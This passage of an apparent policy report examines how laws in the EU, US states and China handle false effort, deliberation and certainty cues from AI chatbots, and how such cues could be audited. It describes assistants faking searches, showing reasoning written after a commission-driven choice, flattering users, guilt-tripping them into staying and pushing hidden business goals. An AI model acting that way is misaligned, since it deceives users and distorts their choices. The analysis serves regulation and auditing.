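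The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include "temporal manipulation", in which a system alters users' perception of time and causes impatience and dependence. The nine-second pause sounds similar, but it is a poor match because it suggests careful thought and the example is about impatience. The pause also may not be subliminal, since subliminal techniques work outside people's awareness and most people in Tan and colleagues' experiment noticed a nine-second wait. A regulator could reply that they didn't know a designer had chosen it.

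The guidelines give reasons both for and against applying the ban to certainty cues. A system that "incidentally" presents false information, or hallucinates, may fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider has warned users about its limits, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health. But the guidelines also say that a system can learn deceptive techniques during training simply because they improve its performance. A single unfounded "I am certain" looks like incidental false information. If an assistant learned to sound certain because users rated confident answers more highly, that looks more like a learned deceptive technique, though proving it would require access to the training records.

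The third condition, appreciable impairment, is harder to meet. It requires a substantially reduced ability to decide. The guidelines draw on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, so an authority could rely on a likely effect without proving an actual one. But visible reasoning had only a small effect on agreement in the hiring experiment, confident wording had no detectable effect in Park and colleagues' study, and nobody has measured how a false search count affects purchases.

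Most false cues would not meet the harm requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and that its significance depends on factors such as severity, scale, reversibility and the victims' vulnerability. Scale matters, as it does under the American unfairness test, but the Forum reads the requirement as always demanding a material and significant effect on the individual. Overpaying for insurance by $400 a year might meet that standard for a family short of money, but not for most others.

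The ban in Article 5 would fit a more harmful case, such as a medical assistant that displays "Checking your symptoms against 40,000 cases", checks nothing, and tells a man with chest pain to stay at home. If the message helped persuade him not to call an ambulance, the harm would be obvious. The same message would be just as false above advice about a mild cold, but it would probably be legal under Article 5.

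The European Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly because it carries the act's highest fines. That is defensible, since a 7% fine for an exaggerated progress bar would be excessive. But a ban read this way is a last resort against severe harm and offers little protection against ordinary sales tricks.

Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the act is unlikely to prevent harm from long conversations with therapy chatbots, where each exchange seems insignificant but the user's mental state worsens over months. Krook acknowledges that the act covers harm that accumulates, and the guidelines list cumulative effects as a factor, but it is difficult to show which messages caused the harm. The same difficulty arises if false cues gradually lead someone to stop checking answers, because the eventual bad decision may follow an answer with no false cue.

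*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the act in July 2026 but left the ban on manipulation unchanged. Its additions to Article 5 concern AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

### What Article 50 makes companies tell users

Article 50 contains the AI Act's disclosure rules. Its first paragraph covers chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people. The provider must design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The fine for breaking Article 50 can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

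The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the notice required by Article 50(1) should help people avoid relying too heavily on AI and calibrate their trust in what it tells them. False cues cause overreliance and misplaced trust, but the notice conveys only that the other party isn't human. The article doesn't require a company to say how the system produced an answer or how often such answers are right.

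The guidelines list insurance, along with financial, legal and health advice, as an area where users face a higher risk of being misled. One notice at the start may not be enough there, so the provider will probably have to add periodic reminders. Repeating "You are interacting with an AI system" would not, however, remove a misleading claim from the screen, such as a claim that the assistant has compared 214 plans.

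Typing dots can matter under Article 50 because they may suggest that a person is typing. Under the guidelines, a provider that argues its chatbot is obviously a machine should consider the design of the interface, such as a profile picture of a person. Dots that imitate someone typing could weaken that argument just as the picture could. The provider could fix this by adding a notice that the chatbot is an AI, but the dots could still move while the system did nothing.

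The guidelines come closest to covering effort cues in a passage on AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks such as making bookings. Under this passage, an agent should identify itself as AI to the person instructing it at key steps, including when it relies on output from other AI systems. A user might then learn that another company's AI had supplied the shortlist of hotels, but not whether the agent had looked at 6 hotels or 214.

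Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The guidelines exclude intermediate steps such as chain of thought (the reasoning trace) and very short outputs such as interface labels. A "Thinking" label therefore needs no mark. An on-screen paragraph summarizing the reasoning looks more like ordinary generated text and may need one. The mark would hardly help users, because it would show only that an AI wrote the summary, which they already know.

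The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI took effect on August 2, 2026. The July amendment gave generative systems already on the market until December 2 to add the marks, but it did not delay the other disclosure duties, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a note from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Article 50 also leaves consumer law intact. The guidelines mention the directive's ban on misleading people about the main characteristics of a product or service. A company accused of faking a search couldn't defend itself by saying it had disclosed the use of AI.

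### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

American states began passing laws on companion chatbots after lawsuits and news reports about users, many of them young, who harmed themselves or died by suicide. The laws therefore focus on crisis referrals, protection for minors and notices that the chatbot isn't human. The table compares four of these laws.

| Law | Chatbots covered | Notice that the chatbot isn't human | Who can sue | In force |
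|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | If a reasonable person might take it for a human | People injured by a violation | January 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Simulate a lasting relationship, using memory and unprompted questions about feelings | At the start and at least every three hours | The attorney general | November 2025 |
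| Washington HB 2225 | Have humanlike features and sustain a relationship | Required | The attorney general and injured consumers | January 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Companion chatbots | Required | Individuals, for $1,000 per violation | January 2027 |

Whether these laws apply to a general assistant depends on their definitions. New York's is fairly narrow, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out, because it depends on specific features. An assistant that never asks about the user's feelings unprompted probably falls outside it. California's is broader, since many people would say that ChatGPT can meet a social need. California exempts customer-service bots, which would probably include the insurance assistant. Washington's definition could cover more companies than expect it. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) warns that a chatbot a business uses to build brand loyalty may easily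 count as a "companion".

Even when these laws apply, they do little about false cues, because the notices they require don't address such cues. California's notice may not appear in a product that users plainly recognize as AI, except for the reminders every three hours for known minors.

The gap also affects the companion apps these laws were written for. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded scripted sessions with the five most popular ones and noted the dark patterns on each screen. They found 87 instances of what they call information-flow patterns, which include misleading claims and hidden or delayed facts. One app, Replika, gives its character a diary and a detailed memory. The researchers think these features reinforce the illusion that the character is active while the app is closed. This is close to a false effort cue, and a notice that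 the character isn't human wouldn't correct it, because a user could accept that Replika is software and still believe it had been thinking about her all afternoon.

Washington's law does more than require a notice. It restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors, such as building a romantic bond or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. The law might well prohibit a chatbot from telling a 15-year-old "I stayed up all night thinking about you," which is a false claim about deliberation. But the message would be illegal because it is romantic, whether or not the claim was true. The chatbot could still falsely tell her that it had spent all night on her chemistry question, because that claim isn't romantic.

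The private right to sue is the strongest part of these statutes. Someone who sues under Oregon's law can claim $1,000 per violation without proving how much she lost to the deception. This is a missed opportunity for false cues, because small and uncertain losses are one of the main obstacles to suing over them under ordinary consumer law.

Nebraska and Idaho have passed laws on conversational AI in general, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The laws take effect in July 2027 and add safety and transparency duties. Because of their broader scope, they seem likely to cover general assistants more easily than the companion laws do.

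### Disclosure when a chatbot is selling something

Several states have a different kind of law that covers commercial conversations, so it is more relevant to the insurance assistant. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* (2026) describes three examples:

- California's 2019 bot law requires disclosure when a bot knowingly deceives someone in order to encourage a sale or influence an election.
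- Maine requires a clear notice when a business uses a chatbot to deal with consumers, if a reasonable consumer would believe she was talking to a person.
- Utah requires businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it when the customer asks.

California's law covers deception by a bot during a sale, as in the insurance example, but only deception about the bot's artificial identity. A bot that openly calls itself AI complies with that law even if it then misdescribes its work. Utah's law entitles a customer to a true answer if she asks whether she is talking to a person, but gives her no similar right if she asks whether the bot really checked 214 plans.

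Utah's separate law on mental-health chatbots comes closer to addressing hidden commissions. It prohibits these chatbots from advertising a product without disclosing that it is an advertisement. If the insurance assistant had to follow that rule, its maker might have to disclose that the recommended plan was a paid promotion, but the rule would not cover the invented search.

### Claiming a license

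California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI that uses wording implying that it holds a health-care license. It also prohibits implying that a licensed human professional is providing the advice. The ban covers the system's advertising as well as what it displays and writes. The state's health-care licensing boards enforce the law, and each use of a prohibited phrase is a separate violation.

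The second prohibition can cover some false effort cues. If an app displayed "A nurse is reviewing your symptoms" when only a model was generating text, the company could break AB 489, because the message attributes the advice to a licensed person. A board wouldn't need to show that the message changed anyone's decision or that the advice was wrong, so a violation would be much simpler to prove than one under the AI Act.

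Small changes to the message would take it outside the law. "Reviewing 3,000 medical studies" does not imply a license, even if the system reviewed none, and neither does "I am certain this is harmless". Patients might find either message as reassuring as one that mentions a nurse. AB 489 also applies only to health professions, so it would not cover an assistant that falsely claimed to be a licensed insurance broker, though other laws might.

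Other states have focused on mental health. Since July 2026, Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental-health professionals. Illinois and Nevada prohibit AI from providing professional mental-health care or claiming to provide it. These laws address the "Simulated Authority" pattern on one of the academic lists, but they don't cover an expert's tone without a claim to a title. A chatbot that sounds like a psychiatrist without claiming to be one is harder to prosecute and probably more common.

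Lawmakers had good reason to start with licenses, because anyone can look up whether a system holds one, but outsiders can't easily check calibration or a search count.

### Federal bills

Congress has considered a similar bill, the Safeguarding Adolescents from Exploitative Bots Act, which would set a national standard on notices, mental-health safeguards and breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use. Zweifel-Keegan reports that a House committee approved it in early 2026 as part of a larger package on children's online safety. The bill is meant to protect minors from harmful conversations, and none of these three measures would help them judge whether a chatbot's displayed work was real.

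The GUARD Act, as introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would come a little closer by requiring chatbots to tell users regularly that the chatbot is not human and does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. Unlike the state companion notices, the second notice corrects a mistaken belief about the quality of the advice. But like the warnings in the Italian cases, it would be the same for good and bad answers. Someone comparing insurance plans might also reasonably think that a search isn't a financial service.

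### China's draft on human-like AI

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, opened a consultation on draft rules for human-like interactive AI. The draft covered services that simulate human personality and thinking and that engage users emotionally. Like the American laws, it required a prominent notice that the user was dealing with AI. It also required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

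The draft covered manipulation and dependence much more fully than the American laws. Providers could not make it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or get them addicted, and they had to step in when users showed signs of dependence. They also could not use misleading information, manipulative algorithms or "emotional traps" to push users into unreasonable decisions.

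The wording on misleading information is broad enough to cover "Comparing 214 plans". It doesn't require significant harm, so in that respect it is wider than the European ban. But it would apply only to services that offer emotional interaction, so it would not cover an assistant that sells insurance in a neutral tone. A companion character that invented a search before recommending the same plan might break the rule. This is odd, because people may be more likely to believe a search count from a businesslike assistant than from a companion character.

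### Which cues each law reaches

This table shows whether each measure would restrict a false cue in a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. It leaves out ordinary consumer law, which still applies alongside all of these measures.

| Measure | Effort | Deliberation | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | If significant harm is likely | If significant harm is likely | If significant harm is likely and the error is more than incidental |
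| AI Act, Article 50 | No | No | No |
| California SB 243 | No | No | No |
| New York's companion law | No | No | No |
| Washington HB 2225 | For minors, as part of a manipulative relationship | For minors, as part of a manipulative relationship | For minors, as part of a manipulative relationship |
| California, Maine and Utah sales disclosure | No | No | No |
| California AB 489 | If it implies a licensed health professional | If it implies a licensed health professional | If it implies a licensed health professional |
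| China's 2025 draft | If the service is emotional and the user is misled into an unreasonable decision | Same | Same |

The disclosure laws require companies to disclose that a user is dealing with a machine, but they don't address whether the work it displays is real. The bans in Article 5, AB 489 and the Chinese draft can apply even when a user knows she is talking to software. The European Commission's guidelines confirm this for Article 5, noting that a deceptive technique may still distort people's behavior despite a notice. But each ban has a further condition involving serious harm, a professional license or an emotional relationship, and an ordinary false progress message meets none of them.

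A notice that an adviser is an AI can make a false effort cue more plausible. No customer would believe a human adviser who claimed to have compared 214 insurance plans in nine seconds, but the claim becomes credible once the customer knows that the adviser is a computer.

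## What makes these cues hard to police in a conversation?

False cues are hard to police mainly because they are hard to prove. Existing law already covers many of them, but the facts that would prove a cue false are usually on a company's servers, and a chatbot's wording changes from one conversation to the next. Two companies may share responsibility for one answer, and the harm may not involve a purchase. Investigators can overcome much of this with internal records and enough test conversations. The law itself is weakest where a false cue harms someone who hasn't bought anything.

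### The evidence is on the server

A user sees the words "Comparing 214 plans" whether the system checked 214 plans or 6. Her screenshot proves that the company made the claim, but proving that it was false usually takes internal records. For the insurance assistant, these would be the most useful:

| What the user saw | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|
| A nine-second wait | Times at which the system had the recommendation and released the first word; the code that sets the delay |
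| "Comparing 214 plans" | The log of database queries; the code that prints the number |
| Reasoning that leads up to the recommendation | Times showing whether the choice came first; the model's hidden instructions; the commission agreement |
| "I am certain" | A random sample of past recommendations with that wording, checked against the plans then on sale; any calibration tests |

An investigator could also rerun the request without the instruction to favor the plan that pays a commission. If the recommendation changed, the instruction probably influenced the original choice, regardless of the reasoning the assistant displayed.

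Courts can order AI companies to produce millions of conversations. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, OpenAI wanted to hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. A judge instead required the entire sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and a second judge upheld that order on January 5, 2026, according to National Law Review (2026). The sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the court relied on the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the first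 judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs and parts of its president's diary.

A random sample of conversations would be nearly ideal for studying the phrase "I am certain", but it wouldn't show whether a search ran unless the company had also logged the system's operations. A company may not keep such logs unless a law requires it.

Regulators can sometimes demand answers without suing, as the FTC did in its 2025 study of companion chatbots. Its *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to respond. The agency could ask the makers of general assistants similar questions about delays and progress messages.

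An agency still needs a reason to ask, and simple outside tests could provide one. An auditor might request plans in a county where insurers sell only 12. If the screen still shows "Comparing 214 plans", the number is probably fixed text. A wait of exactly nine seconds before every answer, however hard the question, would also be suspicious. These tests would catch only careless fakes, since a programmer could easily vary the number and the delay.

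### Wording that nobody chose

A programmer decides that a pause will last nine seconds. Often nobody decides that an assistant will write "I am certain", because a model generates the phrase. Training can still encourage it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, it could happen like this:

1. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer.
2. A separate "reward model" learns to predict those preferences.
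3. The assistant's model generates answers, and the reward model scores them.
4. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

If people prefer answers that sound sure, the reward model will tend to score confident answers highly, and the assistant will come to sound sure even when it is wrong.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this by attaching confidence scores to answers. Reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when its stated confidence was 7 to 10 than when it was 0 to 3, even if people had rejected the answer. Preference-trained models also reported confidence near the top of the scale, while earlier versions of the same models used a wider range.

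More recent reward models have a similar bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five, including the leader on a standard ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced by "I'm not entirely sure". When the right answer carried the hedge, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. These models were all downloadable, and companies may use better ones privately.

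This research better explains why assistants omit hedges than why they would say "I am certain". The 2025 survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes one study in which a reward model scored plain statements above emphatic ones. In another, models' stated confidence percentages became better calibrated after preference training. An assistant trained on approval may therefore be more likely to write "Plan B is the best choice" than to say it is certain, though a reader could take either as a sign of confidence.

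Overconfidence can also arise without human ratings. If training rewards depend only on whether an answer is correct, a confident wrong answer scores the same as a hesitant wrong one. In tests on three small models, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that this kind of reward produced the most overconfidence of the schemes it compared.

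Developers can reduce overconfidence through training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty equal to the squared gap between stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer receives a penalty of about 0.90 if given with 95% confidence and 0.49 if given with 70%. Training with this penalty substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high. As such methods become better known, developers will find it harder to call overconfidence unavoidable.

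OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how unwanted behavior can reach the public. Among other changes, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting this behavior. Before launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

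By this account, OpenAI chose the reward and the release, though nobody chose the flattery. So when a model writes the words, it makes sense to treat the company's "practice" as offering a model that produces a misleading phrase at some rate. Test results, testers' warnings and user complaints can show when the company knew. A company that kept the model in use after that would be in a much worse position than one that withdrew it.

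An honest mistake can already break consumer law. Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also explicitly rules out the defense that generative AI made the illegal statement. This rule applies to every law that the state's consumer protection division enforces.

### One screenshot is weak evidence

An assistant can answer the same question with "I am certain" for one user and "it depends" for the next. A company can dismiss a single screenshot as a fluke, so an auditor has to estimate how often the wording appears.

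Suppose an auditor invents 400 customers with different ages, budgets and medical needs, and opens a new conversation for each. The assistant expresses certainty in 120 conversations, or 30%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 400), about 4.5 percentage points, so the underlying rate is probably between 25.5% and 34.5%. If the auditor ran only 20 conversations and the assistant expressed certainty in 6, the estimate would still be 30%, but the margin would be about 20 points.

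The auditor then checks the 120 confident recommendations. If 84 name the cheapest plan that meets the customer's needs, the assistant is right 70% of the time when it sounds certain, with a margin of about 8 points. Even the top of that range, 78%, is well short of what most people would call certain. This check works for a request like "the cheapest plan that covers my drugs", which has a right answer, but it would be much harder for "a good plan for my family".

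Using different customers matters because 400 copies of one question might all produce the same correct answer or the same mistake. The invented customers should also resemble real ones, which is a reason to prefer a random sample of real conversations when a court or regulator can obtain it. The result applies only to the version tested, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year.

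### How researchers audited goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, used repeated sampling to study how companion apps reply when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot. The researchers then sent a farewell chosen at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They repeated this with a new account or conversation each time, collecting 200 replies from each of six apps.

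Two people classified each reply and agreed on nearly every one. Their categories included guilt about leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"), hints that the user would miss something, and claims that the chatbot would suffer.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
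| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app. Across all 1,200 replies, the rate is 31%. The abstract also refers to "real farewells", although software wrote the user's side of each conversation and the goodbyes came from a list.

With 200 replies per app, the margin of error is up to about 7 points, so the audit shows a clear difference between PolyBuzz and Chai, but not between PolyBuzz and Talkie. It found no manipulation in Flourish's 200 replies, but a true rate of up to about 1.5% could also produce that result.

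Using new accounts kept earlier conversations from affecting the replies, but it also excluded any effects that develop over months of use. This omission could matter for certainty cues, because OpenAI found that its memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases.

This method would transfer well to confident wording but badly to fake searches, which a coder can't recognize from the text alone.

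### Two companies behind one answer

An insurance website may write its own progress messages but use a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Google. If the assistant writes "I am certain", the cause may be the developer's training, the website's instructions or both, so each company can blame the other. This is mostly not a problem for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because one company trains the model and builds the product.

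In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much each company contributes. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options and asked each of 15 models 20 times per decision which option it recommended. If a model clearly favored one, they instructed it to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight budget as the reason. That reason was a false deliberation cue, since the instruction had produced the advice.

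Nine downloadable models pushed the business's preferred option in 13.9% of replies without an instruction and 54.1% with one. Three Gemini models did so in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies when instructed, but GPT-6.1-sol never exceeded 2.1%. The business has the motive, but the developer's training largely determines whether the model complies, so both can act to prevent the deception.

Outsiders have trouble telling from the conversation alone which company is responsible. Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognize when a reply used a customer's difficulties to push an option. It was right 83% of the time when given both the customer's message and the reply. Telling whether a business had ordered the push was much harder when the model was also instructed to hide its goal. Given one reply written under a hidden goal and one written without any, the software picked the right one 61% of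 the time for downloadable models and 53% for the others, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it on examples of concealment raised the 53% to 84%, but a real auditor may not know how a business hides its goals.

Users also disagree about whom to blame. In the interviews for *The Siren Song of LLMs*, 22 of 34 participants held the company responsible for a chatbot that posed as a licensed counselor, and 8 blamed the model. When a chatbot invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company.

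The best starting point is to hold the business that deals with the customer responsible, as British regulators do. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) includes the example of a service that uses an AI agent to find the cheapest deals, much like the insurance assistant. The business should clearly disclose how much of the market the agent searched, which data it used, and any links with suppliers.

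Holding the seller responsible gives businesses a reason to test a model before they rent it and to demand evidence of calibration. Regulators would still need to investigate developers, because a website can filter out the phrase "I am certain" but can't change how the developer trains the model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms require businesses to register their commercial goals, so an auditor could look up a goal instead of guessing. A business might omit a goal it wanted to hide, but proving that an entry is false would be easier than proving a motive.

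### Harm without a purchase

Suppose a free assistant that earns no commission tells a user it is certain about an insurance plan. She stops looking and chooses that plan a week later on her employer's enrollment site. The assistant's maker has no record of the purchase, and the insurer has no record of the advice. If the plan turns out to be a poor choice, she may not connect it to what the assistant told her.

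Longer use is easier to measure. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who got a neutral farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average, compared with 98 seconds and 3.60 messages for those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing."

In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the line increased curiosity but didn't detectably change how enjoyable people expected continuing to be, so greater enjoyment doesn't appear to be why people stayed longer. An extra minute or so is a small harm, if it is one at all, but the experiments show that an investigator can detect a change in behavior even when nobody spends money.

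Complaints may not reveal the problem. A further 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated the app. They found the "one more thing" line more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them detectably more likely to want to quit the app or warn others about it. Cruder lines, such as one in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm, provoked much more anger and kept people for less time. A company that relied on complaints would therefore have little reason to drop the more effective tactic.

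Testing whether a cue leads people to make worse decisions outside the conversation requires a different experiment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a test in which manipulation appeared at fixed points in a conversation while GPT-4o generated the surrounding dialogue. Participants made a choice after each manipulation, so the researchers could see whether they did what the chatbot suggested. An investigator could adapt this by having the assistant express certainty to half the participants and then sending everyone to a separate site to choose a plan. Any difference in the quality of the two groups' choices would measure the harm, even though the assistant sold nothing.

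### Gaps in law, evidence and enforcement

These difficulties call for different remedies. Missing legal powers require legislation, while missing evidence may only require somebody to run a test.

| Difficulty | Gap in the law | Gap in the evidence | Gap in enforcement capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Small, since authorities can demand records | The company may never have logged the operations | Investigators must be able to read code and logs |
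| Authorship | Small for liability, larger for FTC refunds and penalties | Outsiders can't trace a phrase to a particular training decision | Reviewing training records takes specialists |
| Variation | Small, though one output may not be a "practice" in the US | Few tests measure how often everyday confident wording is right | Each major update may require a new audit |
| Divided responsibility | The developer's share is less settled than the seller's | Hidden instructions are hard to infer from a chat | There are two companies to investigate |
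| Harm without a purchase | Real for many private suits, and for EU cases with no transactional decision | Few experiments follow people to a later decision | Few complaints point to a case |

Automation could reduce the workload of enforcement staff. De Freitas and colleagues had two people read 1,200 replies, whereas Jiang and colleagues used two language models to label 619,600. The models agreed well on whether a reply pushed an option, but less well on whether it exploited the customer's situation, so people still had to check a sample. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) reports a test in which software went through data brokers' procedures for people requesting their own data. The software was usually right when it reported a dark pattern, but it overlooked many subtler ones, including ambiguous wording. An agency could reasonably use such tools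 to choose which companies to investigate, then demand the server records before accusing anyone.

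## Would disclosure rules work?

Disclosure rules would help with some false cues, but notices to users are less effective than they seem. In experiments, warnings and labels tend to lower trust in AI generally without helping people tell good answers from bad ones. Requiring companies to disclose artificial delays might still work, because most would probably remove the delays rather than explain them. For cues that users can't check, requiring companies to report to a regulator is more promising because it doesn't depend on users' attention.

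### Four possible duties

Most current rules only require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, so a disclosure law for false cues would have to be more specific. The notices below are invented examples for the insurance assistant.

| Duty | Sample notice |
|---|---|
| Disclose an added delay | "This recommendation was ready in 0.3 seconds. We waited nine seconds before showing it." |
| Say where displayed reasoning came from | "The assistant wrote this explanation after choosing the plan." |
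| Report measured accuracy beside confident wording | "When this assistant says it is certain about a plan, it is right about 70% of the time. We checked 120 such answers in October 2026." |
| Report design practices to a regulator or the public | "From July to September 2026, we delayed 40% of recommendations by nine seconds. In our tests, the delay increased purchases by 2%." |

The first duty should cover only waits that a designer chose, and not congestion or a slow connection.

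For displayed reasoning, a company might need to say either that the text is a summary or that the system produced it after the answer. These are different facts, since a summary can be faithful to the original reasoning. Neither notice would correct every mistaken belief. In an experiment by Cox and colleagues, people who saw the emotionally supportive "thinking" pane described the chatbot as pausing to think about them and their needs. Telling them that the text was a summary would not correct that impression.

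The accuracy figure has to come from checking past answers. A confidence score is much easier to get. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* obtained one for a whole answer by prompting the model to supply it. If the law accepted such scores, it would add a new certainty cue to every answer, and many of those cues could be false.

### What warnings and labels have achieved

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* tested whether a detailed warning works better than the generic line quoted in its title. The researchers randomly divided 500 people into five groups and had them all use a simulated health chatbot. One group saw only the generic line. The other four first read a series of cards about the risks, written either in general terms or about health, with or without an explanation of how language models cause them.

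The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the health versions lowered it further. On average, they didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on the chatbot. People who scored higher on a two-question test of AI knowledge did gain confidence, while those who scored lower lost more trust and gained no confidence. The study didn't measure whether anyone became better at spotting wrong answers, so we can't tell whether the fall in trust was an improvement. Participants also had to wait five seconds at each card and then answer questions about it, so they gave the cards far more attention than they would give a line under a chat box.

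Disclosing a commercial motive also seems to do little. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalog in which a random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Of those using a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. With a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, the chatbot figure was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The true reduction might be as large as 12 points, but even then about half of the chatbot users would choose a sponsored book.

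The researchers later told everyone which books were sponsored and let them swap their book for a dollar. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, and by just as much among people who had already seen the labels. Perhaps those people hadn't fully taken in the labels. The labels also didn't change the sales pitch, just as adding "We earn a commission" would leave "Comparing 214 plans" on the screen. The researchers didn't test notices that correct a false statement, which might work better.

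### Confidence figures

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 5,151 participants. Each saw a right or wrong AI answer to a gardening, mathematical or medical question, and some also saw a confidence label, a percentage or information about sources. These indicators slightly changed participants' first impressions of the chatbot, but the effect vanished once they learned whether the answer was right. That is a minor failing at most, because by then they had better information. Participants were skeptical of medical answers whatever the indicator.

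The researchers' interviews with eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, are more worrying. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One took high confidence as a sign of effort, saying it meant the system had "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. A required notice should therefore say exactly what its number measures, as the sample notice does.

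Disclosing a system's track record might work better than disclosing a confidence score. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which a system's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did. But those people had seen the system succeed or fail, and a printed accuracy figure may be less persuasive. Such a figure could also reassure people too much. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites older studies in which information about a system's accuracy increased people's reliance on the system.

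Disclosure can change people's decisions more easily than it can improve them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with AI help, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. None of the three uncertainty displays reliably improved people's accuracy, though the questions may have been too hard.

### Why people ignore notices, and what "AI Watchdog" found

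People get used to warnings they see repeatedly, and web users learn to overlook anything that resembles a banner. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review this research in their paper on AI Watchdog, a tool that warns users about manipulation while they chat. They cite a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded messages that interrupted a task much more often than messages that arrived at a quieter moment. People stop noticing a warning more slowly when its appearance changes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested a disclaimer on AI advice, acknowledges that a fixed disclaimer may stop working over long use.

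A notice may also fail because people don't know what to do about it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* cites a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they also explained how to respond. For example, a notice that the assistant checked only 6 plans could link to the full list.

AI Watchdog places an animated dog beside the chat. After each exchange, a separate language model checks for five kinds of manipulation, such as flattery and favoritism toward a brand. If it detects one, the dog barks, names the suspected type and asks a question about the exchange.

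The study divided its 150 participants into five groups of 30. They used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation, and the chatbot had instructions to manipulate them ten times. For example, it called one hotel a boutique gem and gave a cheaper, higher-rated hotel a single flat sentence.

| Group | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% |
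| Briefing before the conversation | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Warning during the conversation, which users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the conversation, with a required written reply | 63.0% |

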